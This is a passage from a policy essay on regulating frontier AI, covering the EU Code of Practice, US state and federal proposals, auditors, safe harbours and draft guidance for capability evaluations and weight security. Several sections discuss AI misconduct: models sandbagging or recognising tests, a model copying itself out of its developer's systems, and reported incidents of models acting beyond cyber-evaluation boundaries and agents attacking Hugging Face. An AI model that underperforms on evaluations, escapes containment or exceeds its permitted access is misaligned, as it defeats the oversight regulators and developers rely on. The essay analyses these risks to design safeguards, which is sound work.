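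Companies also have to connect their existing documents to the Code. OpenAI has published a mapping of its practices to the Code's commitments. A mapping helps an official find the relevant evidence and notice commitments that have none. It is much weaker evidence that the practices work, because a company could, for example, correctly match its cyber tests to Measure 3.2 even if the tests were too easy to reveal what its model can do. The AI Office needs the underlying results and samples to judge whether the tests were hard enough.

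### Is the Code binding in all but name?

Critics argue that companies have little real choice about following the Code. A company that refuses has to explain itself more often, is likely to compare its measures with the Code anyway, and can't cite adherence to the Code as a reason for a lower fine. *Navigating the AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, reports a warning from Meta's Joel Kaplan that complying with the Code and the guidelines could suppress the development and release of advanced models in Europe.

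Much of the burden that critics attribute to the Code comes from the Act itself. Even if the Code didn't exist, Meta would have to assess systemic risks, protect its models and convince the Commission that its methods were adequate. It would also know less about what might convince the Commission. A company that dislikes part of the Code can opt out of that chapter or, for many security measures, use an equivalent method.

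The critics have a stronger case against the gap analysis, because it makes the Code the benchmark even for companies that never accepted it. The law requires companies to meet Articles 53 and 55, and the Code might go further than those articles do. A company should be able to argue that the Act doesn't require a measure it left out, without having to show that it does something equivalent. The guidelines leave room for this, since they present the gap analysis as only one way to explain compliance.

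Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline to sign the Code, but not that the alternative is practical for smaller companies, which may not have the staff to answer repeated requests. The best evidence that the Code is optional would be a decision by the Commission to accept a method that clearly differs from it. No such decision seems to be public yet. The Commission could publish one with the confidential details removed, so that other companies could see how much they need to prove.

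### Is the Code too vague to enforce?

The opposite criticism is that the Code lets companies judge themselves. They choose their own risk tiers, decide how large a safety margin is appropriate, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A careless company could set its most serious tier so high that no model would reach it for years. It would still have to justify the tier, but it could make a persuasive case for a bad threshold.

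Some of the Code is still easy to enforce, because an official can check whether a company submitted its framework, provided the samples and used outside evaluators. The Code also tells companies to resolve doubts by interpreting its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that followed the letter of a measure in a way that defeated this aim would have a weak claim to have complied.

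Enforcing the vaguer parts depends on whether the AI Office has people who can challenge a company's reasoning. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. But this duty is subject to the EU's normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of experts.

A more serious weakness is that a developer can release a model before the regulator has accepted its Model Report, whereas a British offshore operator must wait for the regulator to accept its safety case. If the AI Office later finds the reasoning inadequate, the Commission can require changes or a recall. That may work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but if the company has published the weights, it can't take back the copies people already have.

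More precise wording would help only where experts know what to require. If the Code required 20 business days of testing in every case, officials could enforce the rule easily, but a company could comply by giving a weak team 20 days with an outdated test. A skilled team with a better test might find the danger in 10 days.

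## What do US laws and proposals leave to guidance?

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. These laws list the topics a framework must cover but don't set a required level of safety, and none of the three states has published an acceptable means of compliance. Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety law. The main proposals would add federal evaluators, auditors or minimum standards, and most would not give developers general protection from lawsuits.

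### Developers write the rules they must follow

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. METR explains that the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and work with outside parties. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. Each fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

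New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows most of California's approach. It requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

If one developer's framework promises outside experts 20 days to test each new model, another's promises them "as long as appropriate", and both allow five days, the first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise less. But because frameworks are published, customers and journalists can compare them, which gives developers a reason to promise more. New York's requirement for more detail may also rule out some of the vaguest promises.

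These are duties to plan and manage, like those on US chemical sites, which also had to write and carry out their own security plans. But the Department of Homeland Security could reject a plan that failed its performance standards. The three states don't approve frameworks and have no standard for judging whether they are adequate.

A state might instead require developers to keep the risk of a catastrophe below some level, and issue guidance listing methods it accepts. Present laws don't come with such a list, so a developer doesn't need a process for using alternatives. It also has little uncertainty about its duties, because it wrote most of them. But the public is worse off, because nobody in government has decided whether the developer's promises are good enough.

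SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The developer may choose which standard to follow, or explain why it uses only parts of one, but it must follow any standard it promises to follow. Following a standard doesn't create a presumption that the developer's safety measures are adequate. If a standards body published good guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities, the clause would give developers a reason to discuss it but wouldn't require them to use it.

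One part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes much closer to acceptable means of compliance. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is about as strict as California's own rules, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with California's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If it then breaks the federal rules, it violates California law. Even a non-binding federal document could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it, much as a nuclear guide does once it enters a plant's licensing basis. This mechanism covers only incident reporting, not prevention.

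### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Under SB 53, a large developer can also change its framework without the state's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A company can change such a document substantially, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

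A serious argument for the change is that a company pausing alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which could leave the public no safer. But the same argument would apply to any burdensome promise that a developer's rivals haven't made, which is a reason for governments to set a minimum for all developers.

If the pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, continuing without adequate safeguards would have been a violation only until Anthropic rewrote the framework. California could have demanded the company's reasons for the change but could not have rejected them. If the law had set a binding goal, Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge, but it would have had to show that its new approach kept the risk low enough.

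The case is an imperfect test of the law because Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Rewriting the policy may not have changed any of the company's legal duties. This points to another limit of the state laws, which let a company put cautious promises in the document the state enforces and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

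### What Illinois auditors will check

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. METR points out that SB 315 does not direct the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

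Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model's knowledge of virology with a certain set of questions, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 80% correctly. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded a score of 74% and released the model without the safeguards, as its framework allowed. The company can still pass the audit if the questions are too easy to reveal what the model can do, or if the 80% threshold is far too high.

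It is still worthwhile to check whether developers follow their own plans. Many chemical sites didn't fully follow their approved plans, and AI developers may be no better at following theirs if nobody checks. Illinois auditors must also assess a developer's internal controls, explain any material departures from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and officials may ask for access to the full version.

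The supply of auditors is a more immediate problem. SB 315 requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which mostly cover matters such as independence and evidence, not how to test a frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing a bill on auditors, but supporters of audits make a similar complaint.

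### California's laws on verification

California tried to address that shortage with two laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

SB 813 nearly gave California official guidance. Under its June 2026 version, a seven-member state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond them. The commission would have reviewed both at least annually. The minimum standard would have been similar to an acceptable means of compliance, although meeting it would not have guaranteed that a developer counted as complying.

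The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice, benchmarks that regulators enforced in practice, or conditions for complying with other laws. The bill left the standards' legal effect unclear.

The final text omits the commission and the two standards. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider existing standards, consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and regularly review its criteria. California will therefore vet auditors, but it won't tell developers what a good safety programme contains.

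No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a developer's AI, the fact that the developer had an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Irish courts can give similar weight to a workplace safety code.

It isn't clear which standards will count. The agency has to identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for auditors, but SB 813 doesn't plainly require it to publish a list of standards for assessing models. Until the agency settles which standards qualify, a developer that pays for an audit can't be sure that even this modest provision will apply.

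AB 1405 offers developers no legal benefit. Under the text published as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, starting on 1 January 2029. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and they must disclose in their reports what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work, and they must keep their evidence for at least ten years.

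An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text only bars an individual auditor from seeking or negotiating a job with the company during the audit, so the auditor can apply as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes to work for the company therefore has some reason to be lenient.

### How California's safe harbour disappeared

SB 813 began in 2025 as a very different bill. It would have created private bodies called *multistakeholder regulatory organisations*, which would write their own plans for certifying AI models and applications. The state's Attorney General would approve these bodies but could not modify their plans. Several bodies could compete for developers' business, and a developer whose model or application was certified would get protection from lawsuits.

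According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original protection was an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's author agreed to weaken it in April 2025, and neither the original nor the weakened version is in the final law.

| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit earns the developer | What an injured person faces |
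|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional | Loses even if the developer was negligent |
| Amendments of April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care | Must produce evidence against the presumption |
| Final text, September 2026 | An audit that the court treats as relevant but not conclusive | Must prove the case in the ordinary way |

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would protect certified developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, a narrower protection than the original defence in SB 813.

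The best argument for private bodies is that their independent experts could revise standards whenever AI technology changed, while still answering to the government. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 told the committee that AI's rapid and unpredictable progress makes it hard for traditional agencies to regulate. Competition might also encourage these bodies to find cheaper and more accurate tests.

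Liability protection would give developers a reason to seek certification. Without it, a developer has to pay for certification and reveal its problems to outsiders, and gets little in return except a better reputation. The developer also can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care for a new kind of system. A safe harbour would settle that question before the developer spends its money. Ohio used the same reasoning to encourage cybersecurity programmes.

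The Senate committee's main objection was that immunity removes a reason to be careful. It imagined a company that buys certified driving software for its cars, notices serious safety problems and uses the software anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the original bill would have prevented the family from recovering damages from either the company or the developer. The defence depended on the software's certificate, so it protected even a company that ignored a danger the certifier didn't know about. The April amendments partly fixed this by limiting the presumption to developers.

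The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. New Zealand's private building certifiers had the same incentive. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a certifier's status, but the committee doubted that the office had the resources to monitor certifiers. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who bring claims like these, argued that a safe harbour was unnecessary. Courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, so a careful developer can use its compliance as evidence. A safe harbour would make the most difference where the standard was poor, because without that protection a court might find the developer negligent despite its compliance.

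These objections are especially strong while the standards are immature. Ohio's defence relies on cybersecurity frameworks that many organisations had already used, whereas a certifier of frontier models would have to invent much of its method. Liability also has limits, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for all the damage. For the same reason, protection from lawsuits would give developers little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which weakens the case for a safe harbour. California's final law will show whether developers seek verification without such protection.

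### Four federal proposals

The 2026 federal proposals differ in who sets the requirement, who writes the guidance and what a developer gains by following it. Several rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates frontier models.

| Proposal | Who sets the requirement | Who writes the guidance | What following it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, building on the state laws | CAISI | No blanket safe harbour |
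| Anthropic's framework | Federal law, with mandatory testing | The government publishes standards for evaluators | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | A federal regulator, through binding minimum standards | The same regulator, with advice from CAISI, developers and researchers | Compliance with state duties that are equivalent or weaker, but no protection from liability |
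| Great American AI Act draft | Congress | CAISI, through guidelines and voluntary standards | A favourable audit, with no safe harbour in the California committee's summary |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have Congress require developers to evaluate severe risks, apply appropriate safeguards and explain why the remaining risks are appropriately managed. CAISI would develop standards, certify outside assessors and eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, which would put public pressure on a company that ignored a warning. CAISI would still have less power than the FAA or an offshore regulator that can refuse a safety case. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe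 harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones.

In an essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and calls for mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the report's analysis and conclusions. Anthropic (2026) opposes giving developers who comply any immunity from liability or presumption against it.

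The FAA can refuse a certificate because it has both binding requirements and decades of guidance on how to meet them. An AI regulator with the same power would need to define "high standards of safety" in terms that developers could test before they finished a model.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes furthest in defining what is good enough. Each developer would still write its own framework, but a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for it. The framework would have to explain how the developer evaluates each of five kinds of risk, why its techniques are sufficient, and which results would trigger safeguards. The regulator would update the standards periodically and could relax technical details but not lower the margin of safety. A developer could therefore rewrite its framework, as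 Anthropic did with its policy, but the new version would still have to meet the minimum standards.

Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Illinois auditors will check only whether the developer follows it. ARI would eventually let private auditors help check compliance, but would never let them judge adequacy. It expects the volume of work, not a lack of competence, to be the main constraint on government examiners. That seems optimistic, given how much skill it takes to judge a developer's capability tests.

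ARI's minimum standards are requirements, not guidance, so a developer could not use an alternative. Their wording would determine how prescriptive they were. "Run this benchmark before release" would fix the method, while "show that your tests would detect this capability" would let the developer choose one, and the regulator could publish examples of acceptable tests separately.

The Great American AI Act is a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check whether they comply and whether their frameworks are adequate. CAISI would license the IVOs, review their results and refer problems for enforcement. Private auditors would make the judgement that ARI reserves for the government. CAISI's voluntary standards could become very influential if auditors used them to decide what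 was adequate. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the two representatives later introduced a bill, based on one part of the draft, that includes independent audits and transparency reports.

The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before the draft came out in June. ARI claims that the administration has since been "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but gives no examples. If ARI is right, developers face a regulator that can refuse approval but hasn't published a requirement or an acceptable way to meet one.

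### Replacing state laws before the guidance exists

The proposals also disagree about when federal law should override state law, which is called *preemption*. The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt a comprehensive federal framework and, once it is in place, override state laws that address the same frontier risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers. Under ARI's plan, complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still set stricter rules.

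A single national law would spare developers from following several similar sets of rules, but it could override state laws before federal standards are ready to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for specifying preemption much more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the system needs. Congress can override a state law on the day a federal act takes effect, whereas CAISI might need years to write good standards and certify enough assessors. In the meantime, developers could have only a broad federal goal that nobody was ready to interpret. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal standard that replaces it is ready.

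## What would guidance for a frontier AI requirement contain?

Guidance for developers would have to explain what the requirement is for, which methods the regulator accepts, what evidence to collect, when the results stop being valid, how good an alternative method must be, and when the guidance expires. The EU's Code covers some of this for general-purpose models, but gives the AI Office little help in deciding whether an alternative is as good as the published method.

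### A template from older regimes

| Part | What it contains | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and purpose | The binding text, and the harm it is meant to prevent | NRC guides, which explain the staff's reasons |
| Acceptable means | One or more methods that the regulator will accept | EASA's AMC |
| Evidence | The results and records that each method must produce | DO-178C, the standard for airborne software |
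| Validity conditions | Facts that must stay true for the evidence to count | The FDA's change control plans, which cover only the changes they describe |
| Test for alternatives | What another method must achieve, and how to show it | EASA's demand for equivalent safety from alternative software methods |
| Expiry date | The day on which the guidance lapses unless the regulator renews it | Ohio's one-year deadline for adopting a revised framework |

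Expiry dates have the weakest precedent. Nuclear and chemical-security guidance could stay in use long after it was out of date, and AI testing methods go out of date much faster. If the guidance lapsed on a fixed date, developers would still have to meet the requirement. Each would have to justify its own method until a new edition came out, so they would have good reason to press for one. But an understaffed regulator might not publish the new edition in time, and would then have a dozen separate arguments to judge.

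### Tests that don't understate what a model can do

Suppose a law says that *the developer shall ensure that its evaluations do not materially understate a model's dangerous capabilities*. Developers use test scores to help decide which safeguards a model needs, so a weak test can lead them to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. No legislature has passed this requirement in these words, but published practice already covers much of what the guidance would need.

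The guidance would first have to address outside evaluators' access to models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that these evaluators still get inconsistent access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. It cites AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluators are testing. "Sufficient" is as hard to apply as "adequate" in the EU's AI Act, so the guidance should define it for each kind of claim. For example, to test a claim that a model doesn't know how to make a pathogen, evaluators need the version with few safeguards that the EU's Code suggests.

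Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability, which makes the model dangerous to test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Guidance that calls for deep access should therefore also specify how to contain the model.

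Elicitation is harder to specify. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. A model that fails a hacking task in a single reply may succeed if it can run programs, take notes and try again. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The document builds on earlier NIST guidance, follows the steps of an evaluation in order and gives specific advice on elicitation.

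A regulator would still have to decide how much elicitation is enough. It could require evaluators to keep going until doubling their effort raises the score by less than two percentage points. If a model solves 31% of the tasks after 100 hours of work, 38% after 200 and 39% after 400, the evaluators may stop. This rule is only an illustration, and it has a flaw, because a score also stops rising when the evaluators run out of ideas.

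Evaluators also need to be independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but should not influence the conclusions.

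The last subject is reporting. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, says that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and academics disclose different information because their positions and interests differ. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test harness (the software that runs the model through the tasks), the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Like the samples that the EU's Code requires, these details help an official see why a model scored low.

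*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a sketch that is useful for the validity conditions. In it, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the model has exceeded those allowances, the developer must make its case again.

The completed template might look like this:

| Part | Draft guidance | Basis |
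|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent developers from choosing weak safeguards because a test missed what the model can do | Illustration |
| Means: access | Evaluators get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, in a contained environment, for at least 20 business days | The version and the 20 days come from the EU's Code, which gives the days only as an example; making them a minimum is an illustration |
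| Means: elicitation | Evaluators use tools and repeated attempts until doubling their effort adds less than two points | Elicitation is a subject of NAAIMES; the stopping rule is an illustration |
| Means: independence | An outside team discloses its financial ties, and its members wait 12 months before joining the developer | Brundage and colleagues; the 12 months are an illustration |
| Evidence | A report on the system, tools, elicitation methods, resources and checks | OpenAI |
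| Validity conditions | The result lapses after further training that uses more than 10% of the original computation, or once prompting and tools have improved by more than the year's progress the developer allowed for | Buhl and colleagues, who propose these buffers for safety cases |
| Test for alternatives | On the same tasks, the alternative must score no more than five points below the published method, after allowing for chance | Illustration |
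| Expiry date | 12 months after publication | Illustration |

An existing voluntary standard shows how much detail is still missing. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's general guidance on AI risk for developers of large models. Under its short list of minimum steps, developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable misuses, use adversarial testing to look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet. They should also update this work before each major decision on whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model.

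A regulator could adopt most of these steps as acceptable means. But a step such as adversarial testing doesn't specify how much testing to do, so two companies could both complete it with very different effort. The Berkeley profile also recommends that developers document the safeguards they considered and why they chose among them as they did. A developer that did this could more easily defend an alternative later.

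### Comparing an alternative with the published method

A model may fail a test only because the evaluators missed the right approach. So when two methods give the same model different scores, the higher score is usually closer to the model's true ability, provided that the model didn't cheat. This makes methods easier to compare.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer wants to replace the outside team with an automated system that tries thousands of prompts and tools. It runs both methods on the same 200 tasks.

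| | Automated system succeeds | Automated system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside team succeeds | 70 | 10 |
| Outside team fails | 8 | 112 |

The outside team got the model to complete 80 tasks (40%) and the automated system 78 (39%). The automated system is one point worse on this sample, but another 200 tasks could have given a different gap. The uncertainty comes from the 18 tasks on which the methods disagreed, which give a standard error of about 2.1 points. At 95% confidence, the automated system is at most about 4.5 points worse, so it passes the five-point test. It would fail a three-point test, but might pass with more tasks, since the limit would fall to about 2.7 points if 800 tasks produced the same proportions.

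The table also shows that each method found some abilities that the other missed, so the model can do at least 88 of the tasks, or 44%. A developer that followed the guidance exactly would have reported 40%. If its safeguards took effect at 42%, it would have released the model without them. The regulator should therefore use the comparison to improve its own method as well as to judge the alternative. For example, it could ask for both methods whenever a score is close to a threshold.

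This comparison can't reveal abilities that both methods miss. To estimate how often a method misses an ability, a regulator could have someone train copies of a model to have harmless skills and hide them, and then count how many the evaluators find. Suppose a method has a probability *p* of missing each skill. The chance that it finds all *n* skills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does find them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher *p* would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

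| Skills tested, with none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If the published method has found 300 out of 300 skills and the alternative 60 out of 60, only the published method has enough trials to support a claim that its miss rate is below about 1%. The alternative may be just as good, and its developer can find out by testing another 240 skills. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs roughly 475 trials in total to support the same claim. Planted skills may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the miss rate for real dangers could exceed the bound even after a long clean record.

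### When clean trials prove little

The same formula applies to other claims about failure rates. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get weapons instructions from its model would succeed, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. An automated system can easily run that many, but the resulting figure can be badly wrong for at least three reasons.

The attempts may not be independent. Suppose the developer wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the developer has effectively made only 30 attempts, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario means that 3,000 attempts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 1.1%. Guidance should therefore count separate scenarios and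 limit the credit for rewording them.

The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, but a criminal can learn what the developer tested and try something else. Even if the bound holds, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who succeeds can then share the method with others. A developer should therefore report how much time and skill its testers needed to find a way through, as well as how often they failed.

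The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model recognises 2,700 of 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to about 1%. If it recognises every test, running more trials will not help.

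Developers have begun to treat test recognition as a practical problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, with specific thresholds for blocking. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks, and not the release of a model. A regulator could apply the same idea to evaluations before release and reject a result if the model recognised more than, say, 5% of the tests. Recognition is difficult to measure, however, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see that reasoning during training, since a model could learn to write whatever earns a high score.

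### Weight security

Guidance on protecting model weights can be more concrete, because it can name the attackers a developer must be able to stop. A regulator would now have to add the model itself to the attackers in RAND's five security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats a model copying itself out of its developer's systems as a danger that security controls should address alongside theft.

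The attackers in the first three rows of this table follow RAND's levels 1, 3 and 5. The controls and tests matched to them are illustrative, though the controls against criminal groups resemble measures in the EU's Code.

| Attacker | Examples of accepted controls | Test for an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Hardware login keys, prompt software updates | An outside team fails to break in with publicly available tools |
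| Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Encrypted weights with keys in secure hardware, regular reviews of who has access | A skilled team fails, even with an ordinary employee's access |
| A state that has made the company a priority target | Isolated networks, vetted suppliers and hardware | Government specialists review the design |
| The model | No live internet access during training, several layers of isolation, monitoring | Other capable models try to get out |

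The last row draws on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company rebuilt its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI now cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These are OpenAI's own claims, but an inspector could check most of them.

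The 3/*n* rule helps little here. A developer might pay for ten attempted break-ins a year. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 26%, and a real attacker would prepare for longer than a hired team can. Guidance should instead be based on coverage of known attack vectors. The regulator could publish which of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's report its accepted controls block, and a developer using different controls would have to show what blocks each of those vectors in its own design.

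For example, the developer whose chips never release readable weights may want to drop the two-person approvals, which stop a dishonest employee from copying the files. The developer could show that copied files would be useless without the chips. It would also have to consider an employee who changes the chips' software instead, since the two-person rule may have made that harder too. An inspector can follow an argument like this more easily than one about whether evaluators tried hard enough.

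Some of this guidance could not be public. The Berkeley profile lets developers leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. A regulator could similarly name the attackers and the goals in public, and share the detailed controls against hostile states only with the developers that need them.

### Safety cases for alternatives

When a test can't settle whether an alternative is good enough, the developer needs an argument. Buhl and colleagues propose that frontier developers write safety cases, as nuclear and offshore operators do. A safety case for a model has four parts: an objective, such as keeping risk below a stated level; arguments that the developer has met it; evidence for those arguments; and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer must explain why following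 its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it followed the framework.

Their sketch illustrates why testing alone isn't enough. It defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show from experience that the risk was lower. The sketch instead argues that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. It breaks this claim down by capability and supports each part with evidence from tests, outside experts and forecasts. The claim that the risk is below the threshold then depends on the judgement that these capabilities cover all the important routes to disaster.

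A developer using an alternative means of compliance could make a narrower argument. The developer with the automated testing system would have to argue that its system finds as much as the outside team, that the model didn't recognise the tests, and that someone with no interest in the release date checked the results. The comparison of 200 tasks supports the first claim but not the third, which the published method meets by using outsiders. Writing out the whole argument makes such a gap easy to see. The developer could then keep the automated system and hire an outside team only to check the results.

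Safety cases have well-known weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false confidence, because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The methods for AI are also immature. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent".

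As models improve, it is becoming harder to argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deliberately underperform on its evaluations. The developer of such a model can't rely on low scores, so it has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm or that the model would not try. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, so a regulator might have to reject every safety case for such a system, however well written.

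In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

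By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The process it describes is internal, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees it. A veto held by company executives is useful, but those executives are also responsible for commercial results. For an alternative to a legal requirement, the regulator or an independent reviewer would need the same veto.

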